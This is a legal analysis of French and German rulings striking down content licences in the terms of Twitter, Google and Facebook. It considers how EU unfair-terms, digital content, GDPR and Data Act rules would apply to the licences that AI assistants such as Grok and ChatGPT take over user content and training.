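UFC-Que Choisir, a French consumer association, won its case against Twitter on 7 August 2018, after more than four years. Twitter kept changing its terms during the case, so the court examined four versions. BEUC's *UFC-Que Choisir gets hundreds of terms removed from Twitter's policy* (2018), an English version of the association's press release, reports that the court ordered Twitter to remove more than 250 terms and pay €30,000 in damages. Some of these terms let Twitter copy, adapt and sell users' present and future posts, to anyone and in any medium, without asking first.

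The wording of the licence was ordinary. Deeth Williams Wall's *French court strikes down copyright licensing provisions* describes a worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to use, copy and distribute what users posted, along with the assurance "What's yours is yours". A court that objected to this wording would also find much to object to in the terms of AI services.

The Paris court held that Twitter's users had the protection that consumer law gives to paying customers, even though Twitter charged them nothing. According to France's consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF (2019), the court treated social media accounts as contracts for value, in which people receive a service in exchange for their personal data. On that reasoning, people who use the free version of an AI assistant would also be protected.

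### Google's purpose limit

The same court ruled against Google on 12 February 2019. The disputed licence appeared in Google's terms of November 2013 and April 2014. It let Google do eleven things with users' content, including storing, modifying, publishing and distributing it, but only to operate, promote and improve its services or to develop new ones. The licence lasted as long as the law protected the content, even if the user left.

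In *Jugement rendu le 12 février 2019* (2019), the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris found that users were granting a licence to exploit their work, which is more than permission to use it. The court then applied the French intellectual property code, which requires a contract that transfers an author's rights to name each right separately and to define its extent, purpose, place and duration. The code also makes any blanket transfer of future works void.

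The judges noted that French consumer law requires standard terms to be clear and comprehensible. They found that Google took a free right over all of its users' texts, photographs and videos, which could be protected by copyright, without specifying precisely enough which content it meant, which rights it received and which uses it could make.

The last step is the least satisfying, because Google had specified the acts, purposes, territory and duration of its licence, and the court didn't explain what more it wanted. Its most likely objection is that the same list applied to everything from a private email to a holiday video, for purposes as open-ended as developing new services. The court also applied the copyright rules to a non-exclusive licence, though a company could argue that they cover only transfers of rights. The IPKat's *Paris Tribunal strikes again and guts Google's T&C's* (2019)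 considered this a straightforward application of French law and doubted that an appeal court would overturn it.

The Paris judges also struck out Google's promise that "what belongs to you stays yours", because it contradicted the licence that followed. A similar promise had helped Daniel Morel in New York, but removing Google's took no rights from users, because their copyright comes from statute regardless of the contract.

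The court also held it unfair for Google to treat use of its services as acceptance of its terms, because people could be bound before they had a chance to read them. It struck out Google's right to change the terms by posting a new version, partly because Google left users to check for changes themselves and did not distinguish major changes from minor ones. SpaceXSI also treats use as acceptance, so a French consumer who joined Grok before June 2025 could argue that the move to "any purpose" never bound her.

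In the Google case, the court found 38 of the 209 clauses it examined unlawful, according to Data Protection Report's *French court issues decision on legality of privacy rules* (2019). Google had to pay €30,000 in damages and €20,000 towards the association's costs, and to link to the full judgment from its French home page for three months. The agency story *French court orders Google to remove 'abusive' clauses* (2019) reports that Google said the ruling concerned only Google+, its social network. The order was framed around Google+, but the judges noted that the network shared a set of terms with Google's other services.

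Both the Twitter and the Google judgments could be appealed, and UFC-Que Choisir expected Twitter to appeal. The Paris judges declined to make the Google ruling enforceable during an appeal. But by December 2020 Google's help site carried the full Tribunal de grande instance de Paris judgment, which suggests that no appeal was suspending its enforcement by then.

UFC-Que Choisir won a third case on 9 April 2019, when the court found 430 of Facebook's terms unfair or unlawful and ordered Facebook to pay another €30,000, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook convicted in France for unfair terms* (2019). According to MLex's *Facebook's privacy terms found abusive by French court, UFC-Que Choisir says* (2019), the association mainly objected to Facebook keeping data after users deleted their accounts, and removing posts or closing accounts without explanation. The Google judgment is therefore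 a better guide to licences.

### Facebook in Berlin

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) had challenged Facebook's licence much earlier, starting with a written warning in July 2010. The licence clause, quoted in *Social Media Plattformen und die Rechte an Bildern* (Bunnenberg, 2012), gave Facebook a transferable, sublicensable, royalty-free and worldwide licence to use any protected content people posted. The licence ended when users deleted the content or their account, unless they had shared the content with people who kept it. For users in Germany, Facebook also promised to use content only "on or in connection with" Facebook.

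The Berlin regional court held Facebook's licence invalid on 6 March 2012. Ermert (2012), in *Berlin Court Rules Facebook Violates User Rights*, reported that the court objected to the worldwide right that users granted automatically by accepting the terms. The judges applied the German civil code, which voids a standard term that conflicts with the basic idea of the law it departs from. Here that law was a copyright rule that limits an unclear grant to what its purpose requires, so that authors share as fully as possible in the earnings from their work and give up as few rights as possible. Facebook's clause mentioned only "use" without specifying any kinds of use, so the judges found its scope unclear and the grant too broad.

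This argument weakened in May 2012, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about freelance journalists, that the purpose rule is a way of interpreting contracts and can't be the standard for voiding their terms. The Berlin appeal court rejected Facebook's appeal on 24 January 2014, and vzbv's *Key Statements on the Judgment by the Court of Appeal* (2014) reports different grounds for that decision.

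The appeal judges read the clause in the way least favourable to users, as German courts do when an association challenges standard terms. On that reading, Facebook could charge other companies for sublicences to a user's photographs while the user got nothing. This conflicted with the principle that authors should receive appropriate remuneration. The judges also found the clause unclear because it did not define the licence's purpose in detail, and almost any link to the site could count as a use "in connection with Facebook". The promise that Facebook had added for German users therefore did not make the clause valid.

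The judges also struck out Facebook's unrestricted right to change its terms, under which it could, for example, have started charging for the service.

After the ruling on the licence became final, Facebook changed a few words of the clause. The consumer association vzbv considered the new version the same in substance and asked for a fine in December 2015, according to its *Landmark judgment of the German Federal Court of Justice (BGH)* (2016). The regional court agreed and fined Facebook €100,000 in February 2016. Facebook said it had updated its terms and would pay, according to the Associated Press' *German court fines Facebook over site's terms of service* (2016). The amount was trivial for Facebook, but the ruling shows that a company can't comply just by rephrasing a licence that a court has struck down.

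### The European test of unfairness

The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 applies a similar test throughout the European Union. It covers only terms that a business and a consumer did not negotiate individually, which include nearly all of an AI assistant's terms. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment.

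The EU's Court of Justice explained both parts of the test in *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case. To assess good faith, a court asks whether a company that dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably expect that she would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. To assess imbalance, it compares her position under the contract with the position national law would give her without the term.

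The directive also requires plain and intelligible language. Courts can't review the main subject of the contract or the adequacy of the price if the company has stated them plainly. An AI company might argue that the licence is part of the price of a free service, and therefore exempt from review. The French view that users pay for free services with their data gives this argument some support. The argument is weaker for SpaceXSI, which takes the same licence from paying subscribers, and it fails if the wording of the licence is unclear.

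### Grok's licence and OpenAI's permission

No court has applied these grounds to either Grok or ChatGPT, so their effect is a matter of prediction. The two clauses differ on the points that mattered in Paris and Berlin:

| | Grok, October 2026 | ChatGPT, terms for Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Rights named | Many, including copying, adapting and publishing | Only "use" |
| Purposes | Any | Providing, maintaining, developing and improving services; legal compliance; enforcement; safety |
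| Duration | Perpetual and irrevocable | None stated |
| Passing content on | Transferable and sublicensable | Sublicensing not mentioned |

Grok's licence would probably fail under French copyright law. It names many permitted acts, but so did Google's, which also limited their purposes, whereas Grok's allows them "for any purpose". Grok's licence also covers everything a user will ever submit, which resembles the blanket transfer of future works that French law bans. SpaceXSI could reply that each file exists by the time a user submits it, so each upload is a new grant over an existing work. But Google's licence also took effect on upload, and the Paris court still cited the ban. The IPKat suggested that Google might have to ask for a licence each time someone wrote an email or uploaded a paper, and questioned whether this was feasible.

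The word "perpetual" is also a problem in France, where the civil code prohibits perpetual commitments and lets either side end them as they could an open-ended contract. SpaceXSI might argue that "perpetual" means only as long as copyright lasts, a term that French law accepts. "Irrevocable" would be harder to defend in a contract that the user has a legal right to end.

In Germany, the strongest objection would be that SpaceXSI could sell the developer's draft contract to a publisher of legal templates and keep all the money. The same kind of objection defeated Facebook. SpaceXSI's licence is also broader than Facebook's, which covered only uses connected with the site and usually ended when the user deleted the content. German copyright law requires a signed document to license kinds of use unknown at the time of the grant, and a click does not meet that requirement, so "any purpose" would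 not cover technologies that appear later.

Under the directive, SpaceXSI's narrower business contract would be good evidence against it, because business customers can negotiate. A consumer with the same bargaining power is unlikely to have allowed SpaceXSI to publish her private documents for any reason, forever. Without the clause, she could refuse such uses or charge for them. SpaceXSI could point out that she keeps ownership, can opt out of training and can ask for deletion. A court would have to consider these terms too, but none of them stops the company from publishing a document before she asks for it to be deleted.

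Some of the wording is also unclear, such as "anything referenced therein" and the undefined term "Content". A consumer can hardly be expected to work out whether she has licensed Grok's answers or a file she only mentioned.

OpenAI's permission is narrower, but a lawyer in Paris could object that it names no specific right under copyright, such as reproduction or adaptation, and gives no duration. On these formal points, OpenAI's short, plain clause is weaker than SpaceXSI's long list. OpenAI could answer that it takes permission to use content, which the Paris court distinguished from a licence to exploit it. That answer is convincing for storing a chat or processing a file, but less so for developing new products, since the court struck down Google's licence even though it listed almost the same purposes.

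In Germany, OpenAI would be in a stronger position than Facebook was, because its clause lists purposes and doesn't allow it to sublicense users' content to other companies for a fee. The words "develop" and "improve" would be the most likely to be struck down, because a court that read them in the way least favourable to the user could find that they cover any future product and give the user no share of the proceeds. The permission to use content to provide the service, obey the law and keep the service safe would probably be upheld in both countries and under the directive.

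How a court would treat training is the hardest part to predict. A consumer might fairly be expected to accept training in return for a free assistant, especially if she can switch it off. OpenAI would find it harder to show that a subscriber who pays every month would have agreed.

Google's present licence is more detailed than the one the Paris court struck down, particularly on sublicences and publication. The added detail addresses part of the court's complaint about precision, but the licence still covers every kind of content and lasts as long as the old one.

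### What remains after a clause fails

An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract continues if it can work without the term. A German user who successfully challenged the licence in Grok's terms could therefore keep her account. SpaceXSI could still process her files to answer her requests, because her requests imply permission to do so. For any other use that needs a copyright owner's consent, the company would have to ask her again or rely on an exception in copyright law.

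The Court of Justice held in 2012 that national courts may not rewrite an unfair term, because companies would otherwise have little to lose by asking for too much. A German court would therefore not narrow a licence for "any purpose" to "running the service", although it could keep a separate part of the clause that made sense alone. This gives companies a reason to list their purposes separately, because a court could then strike out "develop" and keep "provide".

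The Paris judges struck out a Google term providing that if one term was unenforceable, the others would be unaffected. They found it too absolute, because losing one term can sometimes deprive others of their purpose. They attributed the general rule that the other terms survive to a well-known European judgment of 5 April 1993, but that is the date of the directive.

French law treats a void clause as if it had never existed. The Google judgment applied even to versions of the terms that Google no longer offered, so a company can't defend an old licence by replacing it. If SpaceXSI had published a French consumer's draft under a void licence, it would have done so without permission, and the consumer could sue for infringement.

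Business users get weaker protection. The directive covers only people acting outside their trade, so the developer wouldn't qualify if she opened an account to revise her clients' contracts. She might still count as a consumer if she used it mostly for personal matters and only occasionally for work. In a 2023 case about a mixed-purpose loan, the Court of Justice held that a borrower remains a consumer if the business purpose isn't predominant.

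German courts review standard terms between companies, though less strictly than consumer terms, and the French rules requiring each right to be named protect authors whether or not they are consumers. But SpaceXSI's European terms specify Irish law. French and German consumers still keep the mandatory protections of their own country's law if the company does business there. Business users generally don't, and Irish rules on unfair terms protect only consumers, so a freelancer may have less protection than a consumer even if the freelancer's files are more valuable.

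### Actions against AI companies

No European court appears to have ruled on the licence in an AI assistant's terms. Consumer bodies have mostly challenged AI companies on other grounds. In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false answers, and later closed it after the company promised clearer warnings.

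A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta, which owns Facebook, from training AI on adults' public posts. The higher regional court in Cologne refused an urgent injunction in May 2025. It based the decision on privacy law and the EU's rules for the largest platforms, and did not decide whether Meta's licence over the posts was valid.

UFC-Que Choisir's case against Google took almost five years from the first filing to judgment. An association that sued over Grok's licence now and waited as long would get its first judgment in late 2031. SpaceXSI revises its consumer terms every few months, so the October 2026 clause would probably be gone by then, but a French court could still declare it void for every consumer who had accepted it.

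## European rules on leaving a service, deletion and training

A lawsuit over Grok's licence could take five years, but some European rules limit what a provider may do with user content even when no court has struck out the licence. They apply when a consumer ends the contract for certain reasons, and whenever the content includes personal data. A newer law helps businesses that have to accept another company's terms.

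### Ending a contract under the Digital Content Directive

The Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, gives consumers remedies when an app or online service is faulty. It also covers free services if the consumer provides personal data and the company uses that data for more than running the service or obeying the law. A free assistant that trains on conversations would normally meet that condition.

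Once a consumer has ended the contract under the directive, *Article 16 Obligations of the trader in the event of termination* requires the company to handle her personal data in line with the GDPR. The company must also stop using any other content she "provided or created" while using the service, with four exceptions. If she asks, it must let her retrieve most of this content free of charge in a common, machine-readable format.

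A company can't contract out of these duties. SpaceXSI therefore couldn't rely on the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable" against a German consumer who had ended her contract in this way. Its choice of Irish law wouldn't change this, because Ireland has implemented the directive too. SpaceXSI's European terms also cover British users, who have no such right because the United Kingdom left the EU before the rules took effect.

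Article 16 doesn't depend on copyright, so it would stop Midjourney from using a picture that a consumer had created there even if nobody owned the copyright in it. But the duty binds only the company that had the contract with the consumer. If SpaceXSI had already sublicensed a consumer's short story to a publisher, Article 16 wouldn't clearly require the publisher to stop selling it.

### What the exceptions cover

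Like the rules on unfair terms, the directive doesn't cover the developer's client work. Suppose instead that she writes a detective story in her free time. She uploads the manuscript to an assistant, discusses the plot in a long chat and has the assistant draw a cover.

The manuscript is the easiest case. It's useful outside the service, she wrote it alone, and the company can find it in her account, so no exception applies and the company must stop using it.

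The company must stop using the paragraphs of the story that the consumer typed into the chat, but exceptions let it keep using some other content. One is for content with no use outside the service, such as the instruction "make that shorter" or a saved preference for brief answers. Another is for content that relates only to her activity on the service, such as a record of when she logged in.

The company could argue that she didn't "create" the cover, because its model generated the picture. She could answer that the rule covers what consumers create by using a service, so software always does part of the work. Her reading seems better, though no court appears to have decided this for AI-generated pictures.

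A third exception allows a company to keep using content that the consumer generated jointly with others, if other consumers can still use it. This wouldn't apply to a cover she made in a private chat, but it probably would apply to a public Midjourney picture that other users had remixed.

The last exception matters most for training. It lets a company keep using content that it has combined with other data and can't separate, or can separate only with disproportionate effort. A trained model fits this description well, if its weights count as her content at all. But if her manuscript is still one record in the training dataset, labelled with her account number, an engineer can remove it, and the company shouldn't train its next model on the manuscript.

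If the company had removed the account number when it built the dataset, it would say that finding her story was too much work, although a search for a distinctive sentence might still find it with little effort. The exception therefore favours companies that detach content from accounts early and train on it quickly.

### Cancelling without a reason

Article 16 applies only when a consumer ends the contract under the directive because the company failed to supply the service, supplied a faulty one and didn't fix it, or changed it in a way that significantly harms her use of it. A paying subscriber can't end the contract over a minor fault. Someone who closes her Grok account because she prefers Claude has no right under Article 16 to make SpaceXSI stop using her story.

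The European Commission (2015) also proposed rules on ending long-term contracts, but the final directive does not include them. Beale (2021), in *Digital Content Directive And Rules For Contracts On Continuous Supply*, examined the gaps the directive leaves for such contracts.

Consumers whose repositories Grok Build uploaded might have a valid ground for leaving. The directive requires a service to be as secure as consumers can reasonably expect from services of that type, and in cereblab's tests Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundles. A breach of the GDPR can also count as a fault. But consumers normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, and SpaceXSI stopped the uploads in July. These consumers would have to argue that the fault was serious enough to justify leaving at once.

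The European Union lets a company modify a continuing service beyond routine maintenance only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason, among other conditions. These rules concern changes to the service, so a wider licence is a weaker ground for leaving. Grok, for example, worked as before when SpaceXSI widened its licence to "any purpose" in June 2025.

Consumers who withdraw within 14 days have better protection, because a separate EU directive of 2019 added the same duty, with the same exceptions, to the right of withdrawal. SpaceXSI's European terms mention only a refund, but a consumer who withdraws in time can also require the company to stop using her manuscript.

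After that, ordinary cancellation doesn't end a perpetual licence unless the clause is unfair or national law gives the consumer a right to end it. Data protection law applies however the consumer leaves the service.

### Why accepting a licence isn't consent

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, so the term includes most of what an assistant stores under a user's name. Consent is one of the six legal grounds on which a company may process personal data.

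Consent under the GDPR must be specific, informed and freely given. The company must ask for it separately from other matters and let people withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Clicking "accept" on terms that also cover matters such as payment and the jurisdiction of Texas courts doesn't meet this standard, and consent that can't be withdrawn isn't valid. The terms also can't supply consent from the client whose bank details are in the draft, because the client never accepted them.

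A company may also process a person's data if this is necessary to perform a contract with them. In a 2023 case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to what the customer signed up for. Reading the developer's draft is necessary to revise it, but training a future model on the draft isn't.

Companies that train on user content therefore mostly rely on *legitimate interests*, a legal ground that doesn't require the person's agreement. Kelly and O'Shea report that both X and Meta chose it. The training opt-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic are also consistent with it, since a company that relied on consent would have to ask users first.

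To rely on legitimate interests, a company must pass a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied it to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must first identify an interest that is lawful, real and "clearly and precisely articulated". Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, but "any purpose" would not. SpaceXSI would therefore have to name a specific interest for each use, whatever its licence allows.

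The company must next show that it needs the data, that it uses a proportionate amount and that no less intrusive method would work. Finally, it weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, taking into account whether they could reasonably expect the use. The developer may well expect some training if she saw the setting when she signed up, but her client, who has no account, is unlikely to.

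A company can tip the balance in its favour by reducing the effect on people. The EDPB's examples include replacing names with codes and offering an unconditional opt-out from the outset, according to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*.

A "perpetual" licence also conflicts with the GDPR's limit on storage. A company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose, even if its copyright licence has no end date.

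### Objecting, deleting and getting a copy first

When a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data, a person may object. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If it has no such grounds, the person can require it to erase the data. A company might argue that it has compelling grounds for an exception like Anthropic's, which covers conversations flagged for safety review.

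An irrevocable copyright licence isn't a compelling ground, because it only settles whether the company infringes the user's copyright. The client, who never agreed to the licence, can object too, but few people in his position will find out that a developer uploaded their details.

The licence still has some effect after a successful objection. If SpaceXSI removed the names, the address and the bank details from the draft, so that nobody could identify either party, the GDPR would no longer apply to the remaining text. The company could then keep the payment clause under its licence.

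A user who wants her files should ask for a copy before asking for deletion. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the large American technology companies in the EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a complaint from someone whose OneDrive account Microsoft had suspended for an alleged breach of its terms. The complainant asked for a copy of the data, but Microsoft refused and then deleted everything. The DPC reprimanded Microsoft and ordered it to clarify its policies on keeping and deleting data from terminated accounts.

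In another case, Yahoo deleted emails, some with medical information, after the account holder hadn't logged in for a year. The DPC reprimanded Yahoo for not explaining its deletion rules clearly enough. It also rejected Patreon's argument that a user had sent a data request to the wrong email address, because an ordinary support address is good enough for such requests.

### Whether the right to erasure reaches a model

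The user's rights clearly cover her stored chats. Whether they cover a model depends on whether it contains personal data, which the EDPB decided regulators must judge case by case. It considers a model anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, and that the model could reveal such data in answer to a query, even by accident. The company has to document why both risks are insignificant.

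The EDPB also considered what should happen when a company has trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators must assess case by case how the breach affects that use. Another company that deploys such a model should first check whether its developer broke the law. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

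The last rule favours developers. If OpenAI had trained on the client's details without a legal ground and then showed that nobody could extract them from the model, it could keep using the model. The client could still complain about the original training, and the regulator could impose a fine, but the client would have no right to have the model changed.

### X's posts and the training of Grok

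The most direct test of a broad licence against European privacy law concerned Grok. X already had such a licence over users' posts when it used them to train Grok, and it turned on data sharing for training by default. According to Kelly and O'Shea, X added an opt-out only later, and complainants argued that its privacy policy didn't clearly explain how legitimate interests covered AI training.

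In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used this power as lead regulator for the whole EU. According to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), X agreed to suspend its use of European users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the case.

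The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, had noted that X introduced its safeguards only months after the processing began and didn't extend them to all users immediately. The Data Protection Commission (2024) quoted her concern that the data collected in the meantime was being used to train Grok. The regulator did not announce any requirement that X retrain or withdraw a model. On the same day, it asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models.

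The settlement left the legal question open. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X's processing of the posts to train the Grok models was lawful and sufficiently transparent. The Commission was still gathering information at the end of the year and appears to have announced no decision since.

The DPC has handled most other cases by negotiation. Meta paused its plan to train on public posts in June 2024 at the DPC's request. It went ahead in 2025 after giving people longer notice, making the objection form easier to use and adding filters to protect personal data. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to train on members' data. It then narrowed the data it would use, improved the measures that exclude under-18s and filtered out sensitive material such as trade union content. The DPC required both companies to report on their safeguards,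 and stressed that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant.

Some reviews continue. Maples Group's *Legal 500 AI Guide Ireland Chapter 2026* (2026) describes a DPC inquiry into Google's use of Europeans' data to train PaLM 2, one of its earlier language models. Newman's *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (2026) reports a commissioner's statement that the DPC can review whether providers carry out the balancing test correctly. So far, providers can rely on little more than negotiated outcomes.

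### Private messages and public posts

In late 2026 the DPC took a firmer line on private data, objecting to X training models on information about other people gathered through its AI agent, Grok Bot. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report of 17 November, says that X confirmed it had suspended this use. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* describes the restriction as applying for the time being.

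On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) stated its position more generally. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), several companies had planned to train on data that their agents extracted from people's private messages. The DPC told them that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR", and the companies committed not to do it. The DPC was particularly concerned about people who write to someone with an agent without knowing that the agent reads their messages. They are in the same position as the developer's client.

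This position greatly limits a licence like SpaceXSI's. The company's terms allow it to import a European user's X history, but it may not train on any private communications in that history, even if the licence covers them.

The statement is less clear about chats with the assistant. A user's prompts are private, but unlike her friends' emails, they are meant for the provider. An email from the client that she pastes into a prompt would fall somewhere between the two. The DPC reminded people of their right to opt out of training, which suggests that it doesn't regard all training on user content as unlawful.

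Public posts get the least protection. In May 2025 the Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on them. Its provisional view was that Meta had a legitimate interest that it couldn't pursue equally well by less intrusive means. It mattered to the judges that search engines could already find the posts, and that users could object or make them private. They accepted that the data might include information about other people. They also found no breach of the EU's ban on the largest platforms combining personal data from different services, because Meta wasn't merging information about individual users.

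The judges made only a summary assessment. Their ruling gives the provider of an assistant limited help, because private chats can't be found through a search engine. The provider has a stronger case for training on a chat if the user has published it through a share link. If SpaceXSI published the chat under its licence, it could hardly cite that publication to justify training on it, since the user hadn't chosen to publish.

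### A comparison with Brazil

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted against Meta on similar facts. On 2 July 2024 it ordered the company to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, whether or not they had accepted Meta's terms, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. It objected that legitimate interests were an inadequate legal ground where sensitive data might be involved, and that Meta had explained the change poorly, made opting out needlessly difficult and failed to protect children's data.

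The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta promised to notify users, to offer a simpler way to object that people without accounts could also use, and not to train on the data of under-18s for the time being. The Brazilian and Irish regulators thus both left Meta able to train on adults' public posts, provided that people had a workable way to refuse.

### Freelancers and the Data Act

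Consumer law gives freelancers little help, but the EU's Data Act of 2023 may fill part of the gap. It controls unfair terms on data access and use that one business imposes on another, and it counts a self-employed person as a business. These rules cover contracts concluded after 12 September 2025 and, from September 2027, some older ones, including those with no end date.

The Data Act presumes that a term is unfair if it lets the stronger party use the other's data in a way that seriously harms that party's legitimate interests, and it specifically mentions data that is commercially sensitive or protected as a trade secret or by intellectual property rights. If the developer uses Grok for client work, a licence to publish her draft contract and code closely fits that description. SpaceXSI would have to rebut the presumption, and an unfair term wouldn't bind her.

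The rule covers only "imposed" terms, meaning those the weaker party tried and failed to negotiate, so someone who simply clicked "accept" may have no protection. The developer would be safer if she had first written to SpaceXSI, asked for a narrower licence and kept the refusal.

The law also bans terms that exclude liability for deliberate harm or gross negligence, whatever the circumstances. SpaceXSI's liability cap already makes an exception for both. Business customers of cloud services can require a provider to erase their data after they switch providers, but it's uncertain whether an AI assistant counts as a cloud service.

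### Proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. The draft kept the balancing test and gave people an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose complaints led Meta to pause its AI training in 2024, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that the changes would make everything people have ever entered into digital systems "fair game for AI corporations".

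If lawmakers adopted the Commission's draft, providers would have a firmer legal basis for training on prompts, but they could no longer reject a user's objection to training by claiming compelling grounds. An irrevocable licence from the user would still give them no right to continue after she objected.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed mainly at manipulative design and similar online practices. Its 2025 consultation covered subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Easier cancellation alone would have little effect on perpetual licences, because a consumer who cancels without a reason falls outside Article 16. Lawmakers could address this by applying the duty to stop using content whenever a consumer ends a contract.
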